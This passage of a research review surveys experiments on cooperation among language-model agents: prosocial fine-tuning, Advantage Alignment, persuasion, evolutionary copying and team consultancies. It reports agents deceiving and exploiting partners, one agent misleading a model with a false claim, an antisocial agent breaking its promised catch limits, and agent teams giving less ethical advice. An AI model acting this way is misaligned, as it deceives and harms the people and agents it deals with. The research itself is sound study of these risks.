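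U = (1 − κ) × own payoff, given what the agent expects of its partner + κ × own payoff if the partner used the agent's own strategy

This kind of prosociality is unusual because it doesn't take the partner's payoff into account. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agent cooperates if κ is above 1/2, much as an altruist does if w is above 1/2. In the earlier stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, altruists can get stuck hunting hare whatever their w, but an agent with κ above 3/4 hunts stag even if it is certain that its partner won't.

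Lu and colleagues set κ at 0.5 and built their training examples from a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first one's move. For each example, they drew new payoffs and assumed that partners would cooperate as often as people had in an earlier experiment. They calculated the best strategy for both roles and wrote out the working, then the answer. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to reproduce 400 such answers. They used another 400 examples to train a "rational" agent, for which κ is 0. Most examples were games in which the intended type of agent would choose differently from other types, such as altruists.

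The table shows how often each agent cooperated in six new versions of the game. The figures in brackets show how often it expected its partner to cooperate in the same position.

| | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% (33%) | 31% (28%) | 6% (11%) |
| GPT-4o | 97% (53%) | 98% (67%) | 2% (33%) |
| Rational agent | 100% (50%) | 0% (50%) | 0% (46%) |
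| Moral agent | 98% (85%) | 89% (80%) | 6% (17%) |

GPT-4o already cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors, so the moral training could hardly make it more cooperative. The training mainly brought the model's expectations closer to its actions and made it more responsive to payoffs. The moral agent always returned cooperation in five of the six games, but only 32% of the time in the other. In that game, mutual cooperation gives the pair 90 points and one-sided exploitation gives them 100, so often defecting there fits the formula. When GPT-4o was instead prompted to be moral or self-interested, it cooperated a lot under both prompts and responded little to the payoffs.

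An agent can rationally cooperate more than it expects others to, but it is irrational to choose an action that its own beliefs imply will score worse. The rational agent made this mistake whenever it moved first. In one game, its stated beliefs imply an expected score of about 36 points for cooperating and 56 for defecting, yet it cooperated every time. Lu and colleagues suspect that it picked up the habit from the training data, which included many games where cooperating first was the best choice. The tests also limited answers to 20 characters, which left the agents no room to write out their working as they had learned to do.

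The training carried over less well to other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with very little. According to Lu and colleagues, a *homo moralis* agent should propose an unequal split and accept any offer. Their moral agent always proposed an equal split, and it rejected an offer of 15 points 98% of the time when doing so would leave it with 10. The rational agent rejected that offer every time.

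In these games, each agent only stated what it would do against an unnamed partner, so the agents never interacted. In a separate test, two agents set prices for competing products over three runs of 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. When the prompt encouraged competition, pairs of moral agents often charged slightly less than the competitive price, while pairs of untrained GPT-4o agents charged more.

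This was good for customers, but it doesn't follow from the formula. If both firms charge the same price, each earns most at the monopoly price, so a firm that asks "what if everyone did this?" should charge more than a selfish one. The moral agents may have learned a general idea of decent behaviour from the prompts and examples instead of the utility function their developers intended.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that Tennant's and Lu's experiments both use only games, and that Tennant's training and test games are too similar to prove that the model generalised. It also criticises both for training the models' answers and neglecting their reasoning. This last criticism fits Tennant's experiment better than Lu's, because Lu's examples included the reasoning, although the results suggest that Lu's agents learned only part of it.

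### What models teach each other

A developer might hope to avoid formulas by letting models practise together, each rewarded for its own results. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played a copy of itself many times from the same starting conditions. The algorithm compared each game's result with the average of the others and made the choices in games that beat that average more likely.

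The models learned to be greedy in all three of the researchers' two-player games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their average payoff started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports the same result for two Gemma models that learned independently. Small selfish learners do this too, so the human habits that language models pick up from text did not prevent it.

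Piche and colleagues designed Trust-and-Split, the most revealing of their games, so that the players have to talk. Two players divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 to the other, and each player sees only its own hand at first. The players exchange messages and then claim coins simultaneously. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

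If both players claim all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per player each round. If they are honest about their hands and the player who values the coins more takes all ten, the average is 50. Greedy models told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

The researchers then rewarded each model for the sum of both players' results (w = 1). Pairs of these models earned 49.9 each, almost the maximum. Against greedy models, they earned 17.5, less than they would have got by being greedy themselves.

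To train models that are harder to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage* is how much better things go after it than they would on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage, and Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

encouragement = own advantage + β × partner's advantage × sum of own recent advantages

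β sets the strength of the new term, and recent rounds count for more than older ones. Suppose β is 1 and sharing lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If the agent's recent advantages add up to +2, the encouragement to share is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5. If they add up to −2, it is −1 − 3 × 2 = −7, and the agent learns not to share. In effect, the agent puts a positive weight on its partner's gains after things have gone well for it and a negative weight after they have gone badly. With summed rewards, the weight stays at 1 whatever the partner does.

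The table gives the average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |
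| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Greed is no longer the better strategy against an Advantage Alignment agent. A greedy partner earns 30.0, while one trained on summed rewards earns 37.1. But in a similar game without messages, the agent was somewhat unfair to a program that always cooperates, earning 134 to the program's 103. Advantage Alignment agents also do worse with one another than agents trained on summed rewards do, partly because two of eight training runs ended in greedy play.

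As a harder test, the researchers froze a trained agent and trained a new model to earn as much as possible against it. The new model learned to cooperate. When the frozen opponent was instead GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to think only briefly, the new model learned to exploit it. Sometimes the new model claimed that it should get the coins because scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

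It is unclear how far the method works beyond these experiments. All the successful agents were Qwen models, and three attempts to train an Olmo model with the same settings ended in garbled output. Every game had two players, so an agent that retaliated hurt only the partner that provoked it. In a larger group, an agent that retaliates by withholding its contribution to a public good also hurts everyone who did contribute.

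### Is training with partners still individual training?

Advantage Alignment can reasonably be counted as individual-level training because it changes one agent, which the developer can then release among unfamiliar agents. The algorithm needs a partner throughout training and uses the partner's advantages directly, but the finished agent sees only its own side of the game. A single developer can train the agent by playing a model against copies of itself, without the agreement of other developers or any change to the rules of the interaction.

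This training still differs from teaching a model good answers to isolated dilemmas. Cooperating with cooperators and withdrawing from defectors is a way of responding to others, so a model has to meet both kinds of partner to learn it. Piche and colleagues sometimes paired the model with older versions of itself to add some variety. When they didn't, their agents became greedy in the game that had no messages.

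Training with varied partners can even lead agents to cooperate without prosocial rewards. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents only for their own payoffs in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents were small sequence-prediction networks, not language models. Each played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, and had to work out from the moves which kind of partner it faced.

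The agents learned to cooperate with one another because each tried to exploit the other. Playing many fixed strategies teaches an agent to adapt to its partner within a game. A partner can exploit this by rewarding the agent just enough to keep it cooperating on unfair terms, which game theorists call extortion. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told each agent whom it was playing, the agents ended up defecting.

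An agent that keeps learning after release may be susceptible to the same kind of pressure. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one language model to steer another that was still learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first model led its partner into being exploited. In a stag hunt, it led its partner towards the joint hunt, which was better for both. These experiments and Weis's again involved two agents at a time.

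Testing matters as much as training. A developer who tested models only against copies of themselves would choose the one trained on summed rewards, which greedy agents can exploit, because it scored 49.9 in that test and the one trained with Advantage Alignment scored 41.6.

### Partners that nobody chose

After release, an agent will meet models that its developer did not train and may know nothing about, and these models vary widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed unpredictably from one version of a model to the next.

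Whether a model cooperates can depend more on its partner than on its own tendencies. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger general-purpose models always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when they played copies of themselves or one another. But every pairing of a larger model with an 8-billion-parameter model that usually defected fell into mutual defection. Defecting in return at least protected the larger models.

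In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to win such partners over. In their game, two teams of five agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Teammates discuss each move and then vote on it. Each team gains 3 if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count for more, including the last, which counts ten times as much.

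The researchers had a stronger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games and argue for cooperation. They kept the examples in which it cooperated and gave principled reasons, regardless of what the other team had done, and discarded those that reasoned about retaliation. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to imitate the examples they kept. When one trained agent was teamed with four ordinary Qwen agents, the team cooperated in 62% of rounds, up from 25%. Five trained agents cooperated 96% of the time, compared with 31% for five agents given the same amount of fine-tuning on general reasoning.

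The trained agent influenced the team mostly through discussion. When it could announce its vote but not argue for it, the team cooperated only 38% of the time. The assistants sharing an online service in the opening example don't discuss their choices, so a persuasive agent could do little for them. In one comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to promote cooperation, raised the team's cooperation more than the fine-tuned agent did.

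The trained agents were more effective in bigger teams. In teams of 10 and 15, where everyone heard every argument, one trained agent was enough to raise cooperation from 40–60% to at least 98%. But the researchers had removed retaliation from the training data, so the agents argue for cooperating even with a team that keeps defecting. If the other team defects in the last round, a team that follows this advice loses 60 points instead of 30.

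Hsing and colleagues also ran the largest test of trained language models described here, with 100 agents in a simulated world called Sugarscape. Agents gather sugar and spice, need both to live, and trade in pairs. Either side can break a deal. The researchers told every agent to exploit the others. When all the agents were trained, 91.5% of encounters ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6% when none were, and far fewer agents starved. The trained agents had trained only on the team game, so they stayed cooperative in a new environment and despite an instruction to be selfish.

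This is the best evidence so far that training individuals can change how a population behaves, but the setting was favourable. Trading keeps both parties alive, and agents remember who has cheated them, so even a selfish agent has reasons to deal honestly. The two populations also did not mix.

When trained agents were mixed with ordinary ones, the ordinary agents traded well with the trained ones but not with each other. Their success rate with each other was 35% with no trained agents, 30% when trained agents made up 40% of the population, and 38% when they made up half. The trained agents in this test also started with altruistic beliefs written into their descriptions, so training may not fully explain how well they traded.

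Persuasion can also spread defection. Hsing and colleagues used the same method to train an agent that argues for defecting. When they placed it among ordinary Llama agents in the team game, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. A developer who releases a persuasive cooperator cannot stop someone else from releasing an agent that persuades others to defect.

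## Does cooperation survive selfish agents and the copying of success?

Some agents in any real population will be selfish, because their users asked for that or because their developers never trained them to be prosocial. They exploit the cooperators they meet. If this earns their users more, other users have a reason to switch to selfish agents too, and the cooperative share of the population shrinks. Researchers call it cultural evolution when strategies spread because people copy the ones that earn more.

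### Why cooperators trail

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose that a share p of a large population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and agents meet at random for a single round. A cooperator gets 2 from another cooperator and 0 from a defector, so it earns 2p on average. A defector gets 3 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector, which averages 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. The average over the whole population is

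p × 2p + (1 − p) × (1 + 2p) = 1 + p

Every extra cooperator raises average earnings, but defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators. If 90% cooperate, cooperators earn 1.8 and defectors earn 2.8. A user who sees this gap and switches to defecting gains 1, while the other users lose 2 in total. If users keep switching for this reason, everyone ends up earning 1, less than the 1.8 that cooperators earned when 90% cooperated.

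Making the agents care more about others doesn't close the payoff gap, because their users still receive less, and other users will compare payoffs.

### Tit-for-tat

Cooperators can do better if they meet the same partner repeatedly and respond to what it does. A conditional cooperator cooperates with agents that cooperate and stops cooperating with those that don't, while an unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating whatever the others do. The best-known conditional cooperator is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. The table gives each strategy's total payoff over ten rounds.

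| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| **Always cooperate** | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 12 | 30 | 10 |

Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat loses 9 to 12 against a defector, because the defector exploits it once, but it earns 20 against another tit-for-tat player. If a share t of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat earns 9 + 11t on average and defectors earn 10 + 2t, so tit-for-tat does better when t exceeds 1/9. With m rounds the threshold is 1/(m − 1), which is 1/2 for three rounds and about 1/1,000 for 1,000 rounds.

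Unconditional cooperators can undo this advantage. Compare two populations in which 20% always defect:

| Rest of the population | Defectors earn | Tit-for-tat earns | Always cooperate earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% tit-for-tat, 60% always cooperate | 22.4 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 17.6 |
| 80% tit-for-tat | 11.6 | 17.8 | – | 16.6 |

Both populations are 80% prosocial, but defecting is the highest-scoring strategy when the prosocial agents cooperate unconditionally and the lowest-scoring when they play tit-for-tat. The kind of prosociality therefore matters as well as the amount. Social welfare alone would mislead a developer here, because the average payoff is higher with unconditional cooperators even though they give users a reason to defect later. The average is higher because a defector and an unconditional cooperator score a combined 30 over ten rounds, while a defector and a tit-for-tat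 agent score only 21.

If nobody defects, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation behave identically and earn the same, so copying success doesn't stop tit-for-tat's share of the population, t, from drifting down by chance. A single defector would then earn 30 − 18t while everyone else earns 20, so defecting earns more if t is below 5/9.

Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable to mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other from then on, and each player's payoff averages 1.5 a round instead of 2.

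Advantage Alignment, the training method described earlier, is meant to produce this sort of responsiveness, which many language models lack. According to *SODE* (2026), models trained to follow instructions can stay too cooperative and be easy to exploit, while reasoning models may abandon cooperation for short-term gains.

### Retaliation in large groups

In a public goods game, as noted earlier, withdrawing from a free-rider also means withdrawing from everyone who contributed. This makes group size important.

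Suppose that groups of n agents form at random and play the game with a doubled pot for 20 rounds. Conditional cooperators contribute in the first round and go on contributing as long as everybody else does. One free-rider is enough to end all contributions after the first round. If a share p of the population are conditional cooperators, the n − 1 partners of any one of them will all be conditional cooperators with probability p^(n−1). The group then earns 2 each instead of 1 in the remaining 19 rounds. Contributing in the first round costs 1 − 2/n, so conditional cooperators earn more than free-riders if

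19 × p^(n−1) > 1 − 2/n

In groups of 4, this holds once conditional cooperators make up 30% of the population. In groups of 64, they must make up 95%.

A more lenient rule is to keep contributing while at least half of the group does. This prevents one free-rider from ending cooperation, but it leaves many free-riders unpunished. In a group of 64 with 32 contributors, each contributor gets 1 per round, the same as if nobody contributed, and each free-rider gets 2.

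### Strategies for repeated pairs

Experiments with language models fit this arithmetic fairly well. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into programs, 25 for each attitude. The cooperative and neutral programs mostly cooperated first and then played something like tit-for-tat.

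The team then simulated selection in populations of 12 agents. At each step, every agent played every other, and a copy of one agent replaced another picked at random. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. The simulation ended when all 12 had the same attitude.

When the population started with four agents of each attitude, the aggressive agents took over in 4–19% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 33% expected by chance. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, they took over in 35–66% of runs, compared with 67% by chance. So aggression was usually a disadvantage, but rarely a large enough one to stop aggressive agents from taking over when they started as the majority.

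Mistakes helped the aggressive agents. When Willis and colleagues flipped each move with 10% probability, aggressive agents took over in 15–37% of runs from a balanced start. The researchers suggest that these mistakes hide aggression, since a partner can't tell an accident from an attempt to exploit it.

Asking ChatGPT-4o to criticise and rewrite its strategies also raised the aggressive ones' average payoff against cooperative ones, from 2.09 to 2.57 per round, while cooperative strategies were already earning about 3 with each other. The rewritten aggressive strategies earned more partly because they cooperated more often.

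*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Aggressive agents took over in 2–27% of runs when the starting population was balanced and there was no noise. They took over in 52–77% of runs when they started in the majority and there was noise. The highest rate, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, is above what chance would give. The newer models' strategies are therefore about as resistant to aggression as the older models', as long as aggressive agents don't start in the majority.

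These games are favourable to cooperation. Each agent knows which partner defected, and has 1,000 rounds in which to respond.

### Strategies for hundreds of agents

The outcome was much worse when Willis and colleagues moved to large anonymous groups in their 2026 study. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies based on prosocial or selfish words, which the study labels Collective and Selfish. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games (public goods, collective risk and common pool), 9,216 in all. Each agent saw only how many of the others had cooperated in earlier rounds, not which ones, and couldn't send messages.

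The researchers first mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in every possible proportion, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They drew 200 random groups for each mixture. In the public goods game, welfare in Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when the Collective share was around 40%. Groups made up mostly of GPT's Selfish strategies had almost the lowest possible welfare.

The programs' rules explain this result. GPT's most typical Selfish strategy defects in the first round, and defects permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others cooperated. A group of copies of this program never contributes anything. GPT's most typical Collective strategy follows the lenient rule described above, contributing whenever at least half of the group contributed in the previous round. Claude's is even more forgiving, and contributes a quarter of the time even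 when nobody else does.

Gemini's Selfish strategies were much more likely to cooperate in the first round, and groups of only these strategies still achieved good welfare in the public goods game. But Gemini did badly in large groups in the common pool game. With 64 agents, even its all-Collective group achieved only half of the possible welfare, while Claude's and GPT's did well at every size. A developer who tested only groups of four would have thought Gemini the safest of the three models in that game.

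Willis and colleagues then let success spread. They simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, each user's agent played at least four games in random groups. The user then looked at one other user and switched to that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

Here the gap is the other user's payoff minus one's own, with payoffs scaled from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest), and β sets how strongly users respond to it. The main experiment used β = 1, which makes users fairly indifferent to the gap. They switch 50% of the time if the payoffs are equal, 52% if the other user is 0.1 ahead, and 73% if the other user is ahead by the maximum of 1. Users also occasionally changed model or attitude at random.

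The table shows the percentage of users with each combination after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. The last row gives welfare as a percentage of the range between the worst and best possible outcomes.

| | Public goods, groups of 4 | Collective risk, groups of 4 | Common pool, groups of 4 | Public goods, groups of 64 | Collective risk, groups of 64 | Common pool, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
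| Claude, Collective | 13 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude, Selfish | 24 | 31 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Gemini, Collective | 17 | 4 | 43 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini, Selfish | 27 | 13 | 41 | 16 | 6 | 14 |
| GPT, Collective | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT, Selfish | 9 | 38 | 2 | 65 | 80 | 29 |
| **All Collective** | **40** | **18** | **56** | **11** | **9** | **19** |
| **Welfare** | **65** | **57** | **91** | **4** | **23** | **15** |

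In groups of 64, Selfish agents took over in all three games. Welfare was 4% in the public goods game and 23% in the collective risk game, which is about what a group of 64 gets in the collective risk game if nobody ever contributes (24%). Welfare in that game is lowest when the group falls just one contributor short.

The results for groups of four are better, but they offer little support for prosocial prompts. If payoffs had no influence, random changes would keep the Collective share at about 50%. It ended slightly above that in the common pool game and below it in the other two. In the common pool game, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between its two attitudes, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of prompt, which made almost no difference.

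Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to the chance that some groups contain only Collective agents, which then do very well. The calculation above for groups of 4 and 64 shows the same effect. Lucky draws within a generation don't seem to matter, since the results barely changed when each agent played 16 games per generation instead of 4.

In the public goods game, one developer building some restraint into its model may not be enough to protect a population whose users all ask for selfishness. Gemini's Selfish agents did little harm in groups of their own, but in groups of 64, most users ended up with GPT's Selfish strategies, which were less restrained.

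### How much depends on the copying rule

Nobody has measured how real users choose agents, so the copying rule is an assumption. Willis and colleagues assume that users know how well others are doing, have no brand loyalty, can switch agents freely and care only about payoffs. They present their results as an indication of risk, not a forecast.

The poor outcome in large groups doesn't depend on a particular value of β, which sets how strongly users respond to payoffs. With β = 0.25, the Collective share in groups of 64 rose to 23–36%, but welfare was still only 19–26%. With β = 4, the Collective share fell to 3–6%. In small groups, a low Collective share didn't always mean low welfare. With β = 4, only 12% of users in the common pool game were Collective, yet welfare rose to 94%, because 87% had Gemini's Selfish strategies, which conserve the resource well in groups of four.

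Raising the stakes has the same effect as raising β, because the rule multiplies the two. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) calculates that under this kind of rule, very small stakes let tit-for-tat-like and defecting strategies coexist almost by chance, while larger stakes let unconditional defectors invade. Copying may therefore threaten cooperation more where agents handle a lot of money than where they save their users a few seconds.

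Cooperation also depends on whom users compare themselves with. Huynh and colleagues applied a similar rule to the five models in their six-player collective risk game, using payoffs from real games between the models. Within a single group, an agent that contributes less than another always earns more (exactly 2 units more for contributing 2 units less, if the group reaches its target). When the whole population was one group of six, copying therefore spread the model that contributed least, and groups missed the target more often.

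In a population of 30 agents that formed random groups of six, copying instead favoured the model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk of disaster was moderate or high. A low contributor still did better than its own groupmates, but it made its groups more likely to fail and now had to compete with agents from groups that had succeeded.

This is compatible with the finding that cooperation did worse in larger groups, because the two experiments changed different things. Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups within a fixed population of 512, which makes each agent's contribution matter less. Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population but kept groups of six, which lets users see that other groups are doing better. If users share a service with thousands of other customers and can compare themselves only with one another, each user's contribution matters less and they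 can't see other groups doing better.

Rules can also change which strategies succeed. When *CoopEval* (2026) let agents sign contracts in a public goods game, the models that occasionally defected became less common as more successful models were copied.

### When strategies change as they spread

In the experiments described so far, users copied a model and an attitude from a fixed set. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents instead wrote new strategies after reading those of successful predecessors. The models used are now old, but the design is still instructive.

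Twelve copies of one model each start with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents pair up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. The six richest then survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own before the game starts again. This continues for ten generations. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own units, so the experiment tests general-purpose models with a selfish goal, not prosocial ones.

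No two agents meet twice, so tit-for-tat can't work. A donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. This allows indirect reciprocity, in which donors reward agents for being generous to others.

The simplest approach is to give only to those who have given. But it has the same weakness as tit-for-tat, because agents that give to everyone earn just as much when there are no free-riders, and can gradually replace those that discriminate. It also makes a donor that refuses a free-rider look stingy to the next agent, unless that agent knows whom the donor refused. When Vallinder and Hughes reduced the record to the recipient's last gift, cooperation among Claude agents increased less.

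At their peak, agents averaged thousands of units in the best runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hundreds in the best runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fewer than 40 in every run with GPT-4o. Only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. In those three, agents gave away 50–54% of their units on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs to start above some threshold of generosity, but five runs are too few to establish one.

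When donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's, Claude agents did better, though they used the option in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% and became much poorer.

Cooperation may have grown among Claude agents because Claude tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, which would raise generosity even if it didn't help agents succeed. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.

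Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added a control that can detect this. They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 different prompts and had them solve arithmetic problems for pay. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents to create a replacement. In the control, the researchers chose at random which agents to remove and which to copy, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds. That rise is large enough to make the worry about Vallinder and Hughes's results serious, though with ten runs it could be chance.

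The main result of the market experiment is that a population of agents can become less accurate without any of them intending it. In one market, agents earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% as prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" spread. Nobody had told the agents how they were paid or that they could go bankrupt, so none of them was deliberately sacrificing accuracy to save money.

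These agents never interacted, so the experiment didn't test cooperation. But being considerate to strangers may also take extra tokens or time. If so, users who copy agents because they are cheap and fast could make a population less considerate without anyone choosing selfishness. Developers can have a similar effect through training. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that optimising language models for success in competitive markets can make them misaligned as a by-product.

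### Are mixed groups better?

A population with some selfish members might do better than a purely altruistic one if altruists are too cautious. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated fishery where agents starved if they caught too little and destroyed the stock if they collectively caught too much. Agents could punish one another, learn how well others were doing and set a common norm for fishing.

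The first fishery runs used simple rule-following programs in groups of ten. Altruistic groups lasted longest when fish regrew slowly. When fish regrew quickly, altruists sometimes starved because they caught too little, and selfish groups outlasted them. Groups that were half altruistic and half selfish did best in these conditions because their members tried a wider range of catches and could copy whatever worked.

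Language models didn't reproduce that last result. Gupta and colleagues gave agents an altruistic starting norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". In poor waters, altruistic groups of larger models lasted longer, as with the simple programs, while smaller models failed early whatever their norm. In rich waters, smaller models often survived longer with selfish norms. Mixed groups weren't consistently best there for any type of model. The language models only read about their peers' results and didn't copy strategies directly, so they tended to stay close to their starting norm.

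The choice of model mattered more than the starting norm. In rich waters, the model explained about 28% of the variation in survival time, and the share of altruists explained about 2%. DeepSeek-R1 often lasted the full 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30. Each condition was run only ten times, and a group counted as having failed as soon as one agent starved.

Information about who was doing well could also make matters worse. Groups with this information but no common norm lasted 17.6 rounds on average, only slightly longer than the 16.2 rounds of groups with neither. Selfish groups with a common norm but without the information lasted 38.2 rounds. Gupta and colleagues think agents in selfish groups imitate whoever has just made a large catch, before the damage to the stock becomes visible.

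### One selfish agent among cooperators

Cooperators can sometimes get a selfish agent to cooperate. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a Qwen model that always defected among copies of itself contributed 99.5% of the time in a group with four Claude agents, although nobody could enforce contributions. Without an enforcer, cooperators could not do the same with two such defectors. This Qwen model seems to do what most of its group does, so its defection among copies of itself is a poor predictor of how it will treat cooperators.

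Deceptive agents can exploit cooperative ones. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) placed one deceptive agent among three cooperative ones in a game much like Cleanup. The deceiver usually earned more than the others, while a single cooperator placed among defectors earned less than they did. Communication didn't prevent this because the deceiver's messages reassured the cooperators, who kept cleaning while it took the apples. In fully cooperative groups, communication slightly lowered total earnings because the agents cleaned too much and left apples unpicked. The anonymous, silent agents in the study of hundreds of agents might therefore not have done much better with messages.

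Most of these experiments prompt agents to be prosocial or selfish. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) instead fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented articles about how people use AI. In one set of articles, users mostly want to help others, and in another they mostly want to exploit them. The researchers then put the models in the fishing version of GovSim, where a sustainable catch is 10 tons a month per agent.

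Five agents without this fine-tuning sustained the lake for 12 months in all five runs. When an agent trained on the antisocial articles replaced one of them, all 15 groups failed, after 3.7 months on average. The antisocial agent took 23 tons in the first month, and in 82% of the months after it had promised a limit, it exceeded that limit. When the replacement was instead trained on the prosocial articles, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full 12 months.

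But when all five agents had the prosocial training, only 6 of 15 groups lasted the year. Kumar and colleagues don't explain why these groups did worse than untrained ones, but part of the reason may be that the fine-tuned models sometimes answered in the wrong format. The articles also taught the model what to expect of people and didn't directly teach it to value their interests, so this is an imperfect test of prosocial training. Still, it shows that testing one prosocial agent in a stable group can be a poor guide to how a whole group of them will behave.

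The antisocial agent's success was also short-lived. In one run, it caught 30 tons in the first month, planned to catch 12 in each of the next two and took 15 in the fourth, when the lake collapsed. Its total was about 69 tons, while an agent in a group that lasted the year could catch 120. It would have seemed the most successful agent to a user who saw only its lake, but a user who compared it with agents on other lakes would have had no reason to copy it.

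## Why can a team of well-behaved agents behave worse than one?

In most of the experiments described so far, agents had separate payoffs, and groups did badly because some agents gained by defecting. Agents that work as a team for one client don't have this conflict. They are all trying to finish the same job, and they often run on the same model with the same safety training. But with several Claude models, teams behaved worse than a single agent, even though team members can check one another's work.

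### Better proposals, worse ethics

Ten of Shen and colleagues' 12 tasks were requests for business advice, each based on a real case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and notes that its most profitable borrowers include poorer households and minority communities, who often refinance their loans or pay late fees.

A team of agents answers the request as a small consultancy. The managers, specialists and interns are separate agents, each with its own role prompt. They email one another, and a communications director writes the proposal. For comparison, a single agent using the same model answers the same request. Its prompt lists the roles and asks it to simulate a discussion among them before answering, so role-play is unlikely to explain a difference between the team and the single agent.

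A panel of seven language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, using ethical criteria adapted from Claude's constitution. The ethics score therefore measures how well a proposal fits the specification used to train Claude, which is a narrower question than whether the proposal is ethical.

With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics, while teams scored higher on business value. Refusals account for some of the gap, because single agents refused more often and a refusal gets an ethics score close to 7. But excluding all refusals still left a gap of 2.27 points. On a request to expand a social media company, for instance, single agents that did the work averaged 6.53, while teams averaged 3.41.

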